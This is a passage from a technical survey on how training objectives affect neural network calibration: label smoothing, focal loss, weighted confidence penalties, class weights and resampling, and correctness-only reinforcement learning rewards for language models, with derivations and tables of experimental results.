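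Huang and colleagues fine-tuned open models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families on instruction data, with and without label smoothing, and evaluated them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. Smoothing reduced several measures of calibration error, countering some of the damage that instruction tuning does to calibration, and had a negligible effect on accuracy.

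Smoothing improved calibration much more in a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters than in those with 3 billion and 1 billion tuned on the same data. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the smaller models' internal representations, which have few dimensions relative to the vocabulary. This limits how much probability the output can concentrate on a single token. Smoothing has little to correct in a model that cannot become very overconfident, which again suggests that its benefit depends on how overconfident the model would otherwise be.

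### Losing the difference between easy and hard inputs

At their optima, these losses compress confidence reversibly, but Wang and colleagues argue that real training loses information because the losses erase the difference between easy and hard inputs. They trained each network five times and measured ECE before and after temperature scaling. They chose the regularization strengths using ECE on the test set, which favors the regularized networks in the comparison before scaling.

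| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss | Cross-entropy, rescaled | Label smoothing, rescaled | Focal loss, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03% | 1.84% | 1.01% | 0.72% | 1.35% | 0.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43% | 2.72% | 3.00% | 0.95% | 2.54% | 1.39% |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53% | 2.27% | 2.34% | 1.35% | 1.37% | 2.14% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82% | 5.85% | 3.82% | 3.11% | 5.22% | 3.77% |

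Cross-entropy was the worst calibrated of the three on every dataset before rescaling and the best calibrated afterwards. On CIFAR-100, rescaled cross-entropy and label smoothing differ too little to matter, but on CIFAR-10 they differ by more than a factor of two. The CIFAR-10 network trained with label smoothing had the right average confidence but was still overconfident on its most uncertain answers, which a single temperature could not fix. Focal loss also reduced accuracy at the strengths that gave the lowest ECE, from 64.6% to 60.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 72.9% to 59.2% on 20 Newsgroups.

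Wang and colleagues examined what the networks had lost by recording the point in training after which each image was always classified correctly, and treated images learned late as hard. Under cross-entropy, the highest logits covered a wide range, and images learned at different times remained partly distinguishable. Label smoothing compressed the logits into a narrow range in which early and late images overlapped. This is to be expected once a network fits its training set, because cross-entropy keeps widening the margins, so easy images can keep larger ones, while label smoothing pulls every image toward the same finite margin.

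At each epoch, Wang and colleagues found the temperature that minimized test ECE. With label smoothing, this minimum ECE fell at first and then rose, and it rose earlier and further at higher smoothing rates. They suggest that the network begins to fit the hard examples while the penalty holds back the easy ones.

They also tried the opposite of focal loss, $-(1+p_y)^\gamma\log p_y$, which puts extra weight on confident examples. It made the networks more overconfident, but after temperature scaling it gave a lower ECE than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Cross-entropy was already good on SVHN, and mild focal loss was best on 20 Newsgroups. The experiment shows that a badly scaled network can be the better starting point for recalibration, although no single loss was best on every dataset. Horowitz and Gal's results also limit how far the objection applies to focal loss, which still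 had the lower log loss after rescaling in most of their image settings.

### Damage to ranking

A narrower range of confidence does not harm a user who only needs to know which answers to check, as long as the model still ranks its correct answers above its wrong ones by confidence. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found that label smoothing also damages this ranking. In selective classification, a system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to a person or another system. Researchers judge such a system by its error rate at each level of coverage, the share of inputs it answers.

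Xia and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, and a network that labels every pixel of street scenes. They varied only the smoothing rate and left out techniques such as mixup that also alter labels. Smoothing slightly reduced the error rate when the networks answered every input. As coverage (the share of inputs answered) fell, the smoothed networks became worse than those trained with cross-entropy, and more smoothing did more harm. To keep the error rate within 1% on ImageNet, every smoothed network had to reject nearly all images. In one street scene, both kinds of network mistook part of a sidewalk for road, but only the smoothed network was highly confident in the mistake.

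The optimum of label smoothing preserves the order of inputs, so this damage must come from imperfect training. Xia and colleagues trace it to the gradient. Compared with cross-entropy, smoothing at rate $\varepsilon$ adds an average downward push on the predicted class's logit of

$$\varepsilon\Bigl(1-P_{\text{error}}-\frac1K\Bigr),$$

where $P_{\text{error}}$ is the true probability that the prediction is wrong. With 1,000 classes and a rate of 0.1, the push is about 0.1 for a prediction that is certainly right, 0.06 for one with a 40% chance of being wrong, and almost zero for one that is certainly wrong. Smoothing therefore suppresses the logits of right answers most, which brings their confidence closer to that of wrong answers.

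The fix they tested is logit normalization, which divides each input's logits by a measure of their overall size. Unlike the divisor in temperature scaling, this one varies between inputs, so the method can change how answers to different inputs rank by confidence. It lowers confidence most where the highest logit is large. In a smoothed network, an unusually large logit suggests an error, because smoothing suppresses the highest logit least when the answer is wrong. Normalization recovered the lost performance without retraining, but it corrects only the ranking, so the user still has to calibrate the scores before reading them as probabilities.

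Xia and colleagues suggest that smoothing may also explain why earlier surveys found some highly accurate public models to be poor at selective classification. Many of those models were trained with recipes that use smoothing by default, sometimes without documenting it. Bahavan and colleagues later reported that ordinary and margin-based smoothing both made networks worse than cross-entropy did at recognizing images unlike their training data, and that their own adaptive versions narrowed the gap.

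Some regularization can improve the ranking. Horowitz and Gal keep plain cross-entropy and add a penalty when inputs with similar internal features get different probabilities. This improved AUROC over cross-entropy alone in all five image settings. In seven of eight image and tabular settings, it also had the lowest log loss after temperature scaling among the eight training methods they compared. Part of its advantage comes from keeping a strictly proper loss and pooling evidence from similar inputs, instead of lowering confidence everywhere.

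## Extra penalties for confident errors

Label smoothing, entropy penalties and focal loss limit confidence whether or not the answer is wrong. Other training schemes penalize confident errors especially heavily. The Brier score already does this to some extent, since its penalty for a wrong answer grows with confidence. If errors get extra weight beyond that, the optimal confidence falls below the true probability of being right, and even a perfectly trained network becomes underconfident.

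### Unequal weights on right and wrong answers

Suppose that a confidence head gives confidence $c$ and incurs a loss of $A(1-c)^2$ when the answer is right and $Bc^2$ when it is wrong. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected loss is

$$Ap(1-c)^2+B(1-p)c^2.$$

Its derivative, $-2Ap(1-c)+2B(1-p)c$, is zero at

$$c^*=\frac{Ap}{Ap+B(1-p)},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{c^*}{1-c^*}=\frac{A}{B}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

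The weights therefore multiply the odds of being right by $A/B$. Equal weights give $c^*=p$, and a heavier weight on errors gives a lower confidence. If the loss penalizes only errors, so that $A=0$, the optimum is zero for every $p$ below 1, because a head that always outputs zero confidence has zero loss.

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, prove that the formula holds for every differentiable, strictly proper loss with two outcomes, which includes log loss as well as squared error.

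The table gives the optimum for $A=0.5$ and $B=2$, the weights in the code that Nair and Sinaga published with their impossibility claim.

| True probability of being right | Optimal confidence | Calibration bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | +0.30 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | +0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | +0.03 |

The bias is largest at a true probability of 2/3, where the optimal confidence is only 1/3. Above that point these weights increase the differences in confidence between inputs, and below it they reduce them. If half of the inputs have a true probability of 0.6 and half have 0.9, the optimal confidences are 0.27 and 0.69. Their standard deviation is 0.21, compared with 0.15 for the true probabilities. The wider spread adds no information, because the order of the inputs stays the same.

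### Fixed and linear terms

Some schemes also add a fixed bonus for a right answer or a fixed penalty for a wrong one. A bonus $m$ and a penalty $n$ add $n(1-p)-mp$ to the expected loss, which does not depend on $c$, so the optimal confidence is unchanged. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proves this for rewards that combine a correctness bonus with a proper score. Fixed terms have no effect when a classifier learns by ordinary gradient descent, because their gradient is zero. They do matter in reinforcement learning on sampled answers, and in that setting *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) also penalizes overconfident errors more heavily.

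Multiplying the whole score by one positive number is equally harmless. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that a proper score stays proper when it is scaled this way and a constant is added. The bias in the table arises because right and wrong answers have different multipliers.

A linear penalty distorts confidence much more. Suppose the reward is $c$ for a right answer and $-Lc$ for a wrong one. The expected reward is

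$$pc-L(1-p)c=c\,[\,p-L(1-p)\,],$$

a straight line in $c$. It is highest at $c=1$ if $p$ is above $L/(1+L)$ and at $c=0$ if $p$ is below. The switch comes at 0.5 for $L=1$, at 0.8 for $L=4$ and at 0.9 for $L=9$. With $L=4$, the two groups in the last example would get confidences of 0 and 1. The standard deviation would be 0.5, the largest possible, and the ECE would be 0.35. Confidence has become a yes-or-no decision, with the same threshold that applies when a model may decline to answer.

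Tan and colleagues give a test that covers all these cases. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. For the true probability always to be an optimal confidence, it must be the case that

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1}=\frac{g'(c)}{c}$$

at every $c$, with a common value that is never positive. For the weighted squares the two sides are $-2A$ and $-2B$, so they agree only if the weights are equal. For the linear reward they agree only at $c=L/(1+L)$. Fixed terms disappear when the rewards are differentiated.

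A reward can pass this test and still penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence. In one example from Tan and colleagues, the reward is $c$ for a right answer and $c+\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. If the true probability is 0.8, a confidence of 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.039, while a confidence of 0.7 lowers it by 0.019. They trained language models with a range of such rewards, and the rewards that penalized overconfidence more heavily tended to produce less overconfident models. Designers can therefore reduce overconfidence somewhat without moving the optimum away from the true probability.

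### The two-moons experiment

Nair and Sinaga tested extra penalties on the two-moons problem, in which a network separates two interlocking crescents of points. They used 1,050 points for training, 400 for validation and 450 for testing, with equal numbers in each class and enough noise that the crescents overlap. The training loss is the cross-entropy of the network's class output plus $\alpha$ times the penalty on its confidence head. Their code sets the weights to 0.5 and 2 and adds a fixed bonus of 0.3 for right answers and a fixed penalty of 1 for wrong ones. They averaged the results over five runs.

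| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Mean confidence | Standard deviation | Range of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=0$ (baseline) | 0.947 | 0.541 | 0.410 | 0.021 | 0.35–0.48 |
| $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.949 | 0.623 | 0.324 | 0.035 | 0.25–0.42 |
| $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.945 | 0.752 | 0.195 | 0.048 | 0.10–0.35 |
| $\alpha=1$ | 0.941 | 0.816 | 0.130 | 0.051 | 0.05–0.28 |
| Revised scheme | 0.949 | 0.070 | 0.879 | 0.058 | not given |

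The networks with a penalty were extremely underconfident, which Nair and Sinaga attribute to negative rewards. They also conclude that negative rewards destroy the spread of confidence, but the spread more than doubled as the penalty grew, although it remained small.

The baseline does not show how cross-entropy affects confidence. At $\alpha=0$, the printed loss has no term for the confidence head, so nothing trains the head to predict whether answers are right, and its average of 0.41 is essentially the output of an untrained layer. Cross-entropy does train the top softmax probability of the class output, but the table omits it.

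The results at higher $\alpha$ do not match the printed penalty either. With weights of 0.5 and 2, the optimal confidence is 0.82 at an accuracy of 0.947 and 0.80 at 0.941, if every answer has the same chance of being right. If that chance varies between inputs, the average optimum is higher still, because $c^*$ rises increasingly steeply with $p$. Changing $\alpha$ scales both penalty terms equally, so it should not move the optimum. But the measured confidence fell with each increase in $\alpha$.

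Nair and Sinaga's analysis does not predict this fall. They derive an optimal confidence close to 1 for answers that are more often right than wrong and close to 0 for the rest, which is how a linear penalty behaves. At 94% accuracy, this would put most confidences near 1.

Several things could explain the low confidence:

- The experiment may have used different weights. At an accuracy of 0.941, a confidence of 0.13 is optimal only if an error counts about 107 times as much as a right answer.
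- A reversed sign on the reward would also drive confidence toward zero.
- The code requires an uncertainty value that the printed network does not produce, and when this value is high, the reward ignores $c$. If most right answers fell into that category, the head would have learned mainly from errors.
- Training may have been too short, although this is less likely to be the whole explanation. Even when a network is still guessing between two classes, its optimal confidence is 0.20.

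The published description is not detailed enough to choose between them.

The revised scheme used adaptive penalties and cosine learning-rate decay. It was still underconfident, but much less so. Its mean confidence was 0.070 below its accuracy, a gap equal to its ECE. Nair and Sinaga report an 87% improvement over the baseline, but the baseline's confidence head was untrained. They also changed the penalties and the learning-rate schedule together, so the result does not show which helped. Without an AUROC or a Brier score, it is unclear whether the remaining spread in confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

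On their synthetic medical data, a network trained with negative rewards had a mean confidence of 0.880, the same as its accuracy. Such penalties therefore do not always cause extreme underconfidence.

### Recovering the true probability

If a head has reached the optimum for known weights, solving the formula for $p$ undoes the bias:

$$p=\frac{Bc}{A(1-c)+Bc}.$$

With weights of 0.5 and 2, the correction raises a confidence of 0.5 to 0.8 and one of 0.69 to 0.9. It also magnifies small errors at low confidence, by a factor of up to $B/A$, which is 4 here. The correction fails if the head is not at the optimum. For example, it raises the two-moons confidence of 0.13 to only 0.37, far below the accuracy of 0.94. No formula can recover $p$ after a linear penalty or a penalty on errors alone, because many different probabilities then lead to the same confidence.

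Temperature scaling cannot remove this kind of bias. Unequal weights add a constant, $\ln(A/B)$, to the log-odds of being right, but temperature scaling only divides the log-odds, so a confidence of 0.5 stays at 0.5. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to held-out outcomes and can both scale and shift the log-odds.

In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) tested such a correction on a language model with 2 billion parameters. They trained a linear confidence head on the model's internal features, using a loss that gave right answers less weight than wrong ones. Nearly all the questions asked for an answer contained in a given passage, and the model got 81% of the validation questions right. At that accuracy, weights that fully balanced the two groups would count each error about 4.3 times as much as a right answer, close to the ratio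 in the table of optimal confidences.

The head was underconfident, with an ECE of 0.22, but its AUROC of 0.88 was the highest of the eight methods compared. Platt scaling lowered the ECE to 0.006 and the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.09, and left the AUROC unchanged. The model's written confidence had a much lower ECE before correction, 0.07, but an AUROC of only 0.57.

The weights and stricter grading in training both likely contributed to the underconfidence. The automatic grading was stricter in training because most training questions had a single reference answer, while validation questions had several. Alves and Vermeersch name both causes but do not separate their effects. They consider underconfidence the safer error when people check every answer below a confidence threshold, because it sends borderline answers to a person.

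Errors usually get extra weight because an accurate classifier makes few of them. *$TCP_\alpha$* (2026), which trains a confidence head for music classifiers, repeats errors so that every training batch contains a fixed ratio of errors to right answers. It also weights the examples. If a head learns from right-or-wrong labels, showing it each error four times has the same effect on the optimum as setting $B=4A$. The effects of repetition and weighting multiply, so a correction has to account for both.

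### Class weights

Many classifiers have no confidence head but use a loss that weights the classes unequally. Engineers do this when one class is rare or when missing it is costly. In cross-entropy with class weights, the loss on an example of class $k$ is $-w_k\log p_k$. If inputs of a certain kind belong to class $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, the optimal output and its inverse are

$$p_k=\frac{w_k\pi_k}{\sum_j w_j\pi_j},\qquad \pi_k=\frac{p_k/w_k}{\sum_j p_j/w_j}.$$

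With two classes, this shifts the odds in the same way as before. But the weights now depend on the true class, not on whether the answer is right, so they can cause overconfidence as well as underconfidence. Suppose pneumonia cases get 99 times the weight of cases without it. For a patient with a true risk of 0.05, the classifier outputs 0.84, so it reports pneumonia with high confidence even though the patient probably doesn't have it. For a patient with a true risk of 0.001, it outputs 0.09, so it correctly reports no pneumonia, but with a confidence of 0.91 instead of 0.999.

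Caplin and colleagues checked these formulas on 112,120 chest X-rays. They trained networks to detect pneumonia with the positive class carrying 50%, 90% or 99% of the total weight. Only the networks trained with equal class weights were calibrated. The others overestimated the risk of pneumonia by about as much as the formula predicts, and applying the inverse formula brought their outputs close to the observed rates. Each output was an average over 80 networks. Averaging tends to reduce overconfidence, so a single network may not follow the formula as closely.

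Although the shift is reversible, class weights can also affect how much a network learns. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of minimizing a loss that weights one class 99 to 1. One trained on the weighted loss directly, and the other trained on ordinary cross-entropy and then applied the formula above to the outputs. The paper scored both on the weighted loss, using new images.

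| Heavily weighted class | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, ordinary training and later adjustment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (chest X-rays) | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7% |
| Infiltration (chest X-rays) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1% |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

Autor and colleagues found that ordinary training followed by adjustment was better on average in every case they tried, even though the other networks had trained on the loss used for scoring. The gains in the final classifications were smaller, and close to zero for some diseases. They attribute this result to how little the best output under a weighted loss changes across a range of true probabilities. With a weighting of 99 to 1, it rises only from 0.92 to 0.99 as the true probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so the network gains little by learning to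 tell such cases apart. The experiments fit this explanation but do not test it directly.

### Resampling the classes

Engineers can also rebalance the classes in the training data, by repeating examples of the rare class or discarding examples of the common one. In theory, this shifts the optimal probabilities just as class weights do. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained clinical risk models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients, with the classes rebalanced to equal size. The typical Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method. AUROC did not improve, changing by an average of −0.002 to −0.01.

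*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) compared rebalancing methods on five tabular datasets, using random forests and boosted trees. The average ECE was 0.052 without rebalancing, 0.058 with class weights and 0.186 after discarding examples of the common class. Liu infers that altering the data, and not merely rebalancing the loss, harms calibration.

The small effect of class weights may instead be due to the models. In Liu's random forests, each tree grew until nearly every leaf held a single class, and class weights don't change the prediction of such a leaf. A neural network that has memorized its training set is in a similar position, because when a label is certain, the optimal output for it is 1 whatever the weights.

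The worst result came from a dataset with 70 common examples for every rare one, where discarding data raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to having only about 50 training examples left, because another sample of that size gave almost the same ECE. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the small sample size from that of the changed class ratio.

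The inverse formula corrected the models trained on reduced data but not those trained with SMOTE, which creates artificial examples by interpolating between real ones. SMOTE changes what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is. Platt scaling, which doesn't need this formula, lowered the ECE of the SMOTE models from 0.061 to 0.021. But recalibration may not always work this well. Andersen and colleagues cite earlier simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which standard methods did not fully correct the damage from rebalancing.

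*A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) finds that a classifier trained to maximize its margin becomes more overconfident as one class becomes rarer, even without reweighting.

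## Rewards for correctness alone

The losses described so far depend on the probabilities that a network outputs. In reinforcement learning with a correctness-only reward, a language model instead writes an answer, a program checks it, and training makes similar answers more or less probable, depending on the result. Developers use this kind of reward mainly for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. It improves accuracy, but it also favors full confidence in the most likely answer, no matter how uncertain that answer is.

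### Policy-gradient training

Suppose the model gives answer $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, and that this answer earns an expected reward of $r_k$. The model's expected reward is

$$J=\sum_k \pi_k r_k.$$

Computing the gradient of $J$ exactly would require a sum over every possible answer. A policy-gradient method estimates it from samples. The model writes several answers to a question, and the method subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward. The result is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. On average, the push on each logit is

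$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_k}=\pi_k\,(r_k-J),$$

so the logits of better-than-average answers rise and the others fall.

Three common methods differ mainly in how they compute the advantage. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward and subtracts the prediction from the actual reward. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other answers to the same question. GRPO subtracts the mean reward of all the answers to the question, including the one being scored, and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards.

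### The optimum is full confidence

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward $r_k$ for answer $k$ is the probability $p_k$ that it is right. The overall expected reward is then $\sum_k\pi_k p_k$, where $\pi_k$ is the probability that the model gives answer $k$. This sum is linear in the $\pi_k$, so it is highest when the answer with the largest $p_k$ gets all the probability.

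Suppose a question has two possible answers, which are right with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. A model that gives the more likely answer with probability $\pi$ has an expected reward of $0.4+0.2\pi$, which is highest at $\pi=1$. The table compares the push on the more likely answer's logit from this reward and from cross-entropy.

| Probability of the likelier answer | Push from correctness reward | Push from cross-entropy |
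|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.050 | +0.10 |
| 0.60 | +0.048 | 0 |
| 0.90 | +0.018 | −0.30 |
| 0.99 | +0.002 | −0.39 |

Cross-entropy stops raising confidence at 0.6 and lowers it if it goes higher. The reward keeps raising confidence, though more and more weakly as it approaches 1. At the reward's optimum, the model has a confidence of 1 but is right 60% of the time, a calibration bias of −0.4. If every question has a single most likely answer, all confidences end up at 1, so their spread is zero and their AUROC is 0.5.

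A model does not need this certainty to be accurate. A calibrated model that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 is also right 60% of the time if the software always picks the most probable answer. Its accuracy falls to 52% only if the software samples from those probabilities. Reinforcement learning samples answers during training, so it rewards the model for putting all its probability on the more likely answer.

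Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, derive overconfidence from the same linearity, but overstate the result by concluding that any optimal model always writes one particular response. If several responses to a question are certain to be right, any mixture of them earns the full reward. A model that mixes them can still be fully confident, because differently worded solutions may all reach the same final answer.

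Training tends to narrow such a mixture. By the gradient formula, the logit gap between two correct responses grows at a rate proportional to $(\pi_1-\pi_2)(1-J)$, so if one response starts out more probable, its advantage keeps growing until the model stops making mistakes.

A correctness-only reward does not depend on the confidence score the model writes next to its answer, so any change in that score is a side effect of other changes in the model.

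### Negative rewards when the model must answer

Many training programs give a wrong answer −1 instead of 0. More generally, if a wrong answer earns $-L$, an answer with probability $p_k$ of being right has an expected reward of

$$p_k-L(1-p_k)=(1+L)\,p_k-L.$$

This reward is the old one multiplied by $1+L$ and lowered by $L$. The ranking of the answers stays the same, so the optimum is still full confidence in the most likely one. Heavier weights on errors do lower the optimal output of a confidence head, which can reduce its penalty by lowering its number, but a model that must answer can't reduce its penalty by being less sure. This changes if the model may decline to answer, as the next section explains.

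In ordinary policy-gradient training, the factor $1+L$ acts like a higher learning rate. In GRPO it has no effect, because the division by the standard deviation cancels it. If a fraction $a$ of the sampled answers is right, the advantages are

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-a}{a}}\ \text{ for right answers and }\ -\sqrt{\frac{a}{1-a}}\ \text{ for wrong ones,}$$

whatever the value of $L$. With two right answers in a group of eight, they are 1.73 and −0.58 under both +1/0 and +1/−1. Negative rewards by themselves therefore cannot explain overconfidence or underconfidence in a model trained with GRPO.

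### The effect of a KL anchor

Some training programs add a KL anchor, a penalty for moving away from the model's starting probabilities $\pi^0_k$. The objective becomes

$$\sum_k\pi_k r_k-b\sum_k\pi_k\ln\frac{\pi_k}{\pi^0_k},$$

where $b$ sets the strength of the anchor. At the maximum, $r_k-b\ln(\pi_k/\pi^0_k)$ must be the same for every answer, since otherwise shifting a little probability between two answers would help. This gives

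$$\pi_k=\frac{\pi^0_k\,e^{r_k/b}}{\sum_j\pi^0_j\,e^{r_j/b}}.$$

In the two-answer example, suppose the model starts calibrated at 0.6 and 0.4, with $b=0.1$. Under +1/0 rewards, the expected rewards differ by 0.2, so the odds rise from 1.5 to $1.5e^{2}\approx11.1$ and the confidence rises to 0.92. Under +1/−1 rewards, the difference is 0.4, so the odds rise to $1.5e^{4}\approx82$ and the confidence to 0.99.

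| True and starting probability | Confidence under +1/0 | Confidence under +1/−1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 0.70 | 0.992 | 0.9999 |
| 0.80 | 0.9994 | 0.999998 |

A penalty for wrong answers thus makes an anchored model more confident. It has the same effect as dividing $b$ by $1+L$, so doubling $b$ when switching to +1/−1 rewards restores the original confidence. In GRPO, the two reward schemes again give identical results because their advantages are identical.

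The anchor preserves some information that is lost at the unanchored optimum. If half of the questions have a starting probability of 0.6 and half have 0.9, the standard deviation of confidence falls from 0.15 to 0.041 under +1/0 and to 0.006 under +1/−1, but the model remains more confident on the second half. A stronger anchor preserves more, and at $b=1$ a confidence of 0.60 rises only to 0.65 under +1/0. But for reasoning tasks, developers often make the anchor very weak or leave it out, because models then perform better.

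### Right samples and wrong samples

Right and wrong responses affect the probabilities differently. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, calculate how one sampled token $y$ changes the logits. With a reward $R$ of +1 or −1, the update to the logit of token $v$ is proportional to

$$R\,\pi_y(1-\pi_y)\ \text{ if } v=y,\qquad -R\,\pi_y\pi_v\ \text{ if } v\ne y.$$

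A correct sample raises the probability of its own token and lowers the probabilities of all the others, including tokens that would also have led to a correct answer. An incorrect sample lowers the probability of its own token and raises those of the others in proportion to their current values.

Suppose token A leads to a wrong answer, while B and C lead to right ones. The table shows one update with a step size of 1. It omits the common factor $\pi_y$, which PPO and GRPO cancel by dividing by the token's probability at the time of sampling.

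| Token | Before | After rewarding B | After penalizing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| B (right) | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| C (right) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

Both updates make a right answer more probable, but rewarding B takes probability away from C.

To test the difference, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset. They sampled eight responses per problem and updated the model on only the right responses, only the wrong ones, or both. They measured Pass@k, the share of problems with at least one right response in $k$ attempts. Pass@1 is accuracy, but at larger $k$ the measure also depends on how varied the responses are.

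| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts | AMC23, 1 attempt | AMC23, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% | 41.0% | 100% |
| Right samples only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% | 62.6% | 92.5% |
| Wrong samples only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 100% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
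| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% | 62.0% | 97.5% |

Training on correct samples improved accuracy but left the model unable to solve some problems that the starting model solved at least once in 256 attempts. On MATH, it solved fewer problems than the starting model even at four attempts. Training on incorrect samples improved accuracy nearly as much as the standard methods did, and the model solved no fewer problems than the starting model at 256 attempts. AIME and AMC23 are small sets of competition problems, so a single problem changes the score by 3.3 percentage points on AIME and 2.5 on AMC23.

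Average token entropy showed the same pattern. It fell quickly when training used only right samples, stayed close to its starting level with only wrong samples, and fell more gradually with PPO and GRPO. Training on both kinds of sample, with right ones given a tenth of their usual weight, combined high accuracy with varied responses. If the model must answer, a reward of +0.1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one has the same optimum as +1 and 0, so this advantage must come from the path that training takes.

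### Why the two kinds of sample have different effects

Averaged over all possible responses, rewarding right responses is equivalent to penalizing wrong ones. The probabilities of right and wrong responses sum to one, so raising one total lowers the other by the same amount, and Zhu and colleagues' two losses differ only by a constant. The losses must have different effects because real training departs from this average. For example, each update uses only a few sampled responses, and training programs often reuse a batch for several updates.

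A model that is always right might word its answer in two ways, each with probability 0.5. Training on right samples reinforces whichever wording comes up. One update with a step size of 1 changes the split to 0.73 and 0.27. Later samples can reverse this, but the updates shrink as the split becomes lopsided, so the model tends to stay near one extreme. Training on wrong samples makes no updates, because the model makes no mistakes.

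Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, provide evidence that reusing samples lowers entropy. They trained the same model with GRPO on about 17,000 problems. Entropy after training was 0.118 with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. They also trained either only on tokens with advantages of at least zero or only on tokens with advantages of at most zero, which separates right samples from wrong ones.

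| Training | Entropy after training | Average accuracy on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| Right samples only | 0.015 | 42.3% |
| Wrong samples only | 0.884 | 42.7% |
| GRPO with an adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4% |

The models trained on one kind of sample had almost the same accuracy, although their entropies differed by a factor of 60. The entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its probabilities spread out, kept entropy up without reducing accuracy. Improving accuracy therefore does not require entropy to collapse.

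Training on wrong samples alone is not enough for every model. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on three models. Training on right samples again cut entropy, while training on wrong samples maintained it. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, either kind alone improved the reward, but less than both together did. Training on wrong samples matched the combination only when the model had 32 attempts per problem. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got worse with either kind alone. Qwen3-8B-Base eventually produced garbled text when trained only on wrong samples, because the penalties kept moving probability from likely tokens to irrelevant ones. When trained only on right samples, it learned to guess answers without reasoning.

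### Penalties on improbable tokens

Penalizing a wrong response can also concentrate the probabilities. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive an approximate formula for how each sampled token changes entropy. The direction of the change depends on whether the response was right and on how probable the token already was.

| | Probable token | Improbable token |
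|---|---|---|
| Right response | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Wrong response | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

In their approximation, the dividing line is a probability of $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy at that point in the text. For three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, $H$ is 0.375 and the line is at 0.69. Penalizing the first token with a step size of 1 lowers its probability from 0.90 to 0.88. Penalizing the third token instead raises the first to 0.96 and lowers the second from 0.08 to 0.04, because the logits of these two tokens rise in proportion to their probabilities and the first token's logit therefore rises much more. Penalizing a rare mistake can thus make the model more confident in its usual answer, even if that answer is also wrong.

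Training on wrong samples still keeps entropy high overall, because the model samples probable tokens far more often than improbable ones. Tang and colleagues found that giving extra weight to the least probable tokens in wrong responses reduced entropy, while giving extra weight to the most probable ones raised it.

The clipping rule in PPO and GRPO also affects entropy. It stops pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set fraction, usually 20%. In Jin and colleagues' runs, letting the probabilities of penalized tokens fall by up to 28% lowered the final entropy slightly, from 0.018 to 0.016, while limiting the fall to 12% raised it to 0.047. Letting the probabilities of rewarded tokens rise by up to 28% raised it much more, to 0.54. The rule mostly blocks updates to improbable tokens because their probabilities change by large fractions most easily.

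### Measured confidence after training

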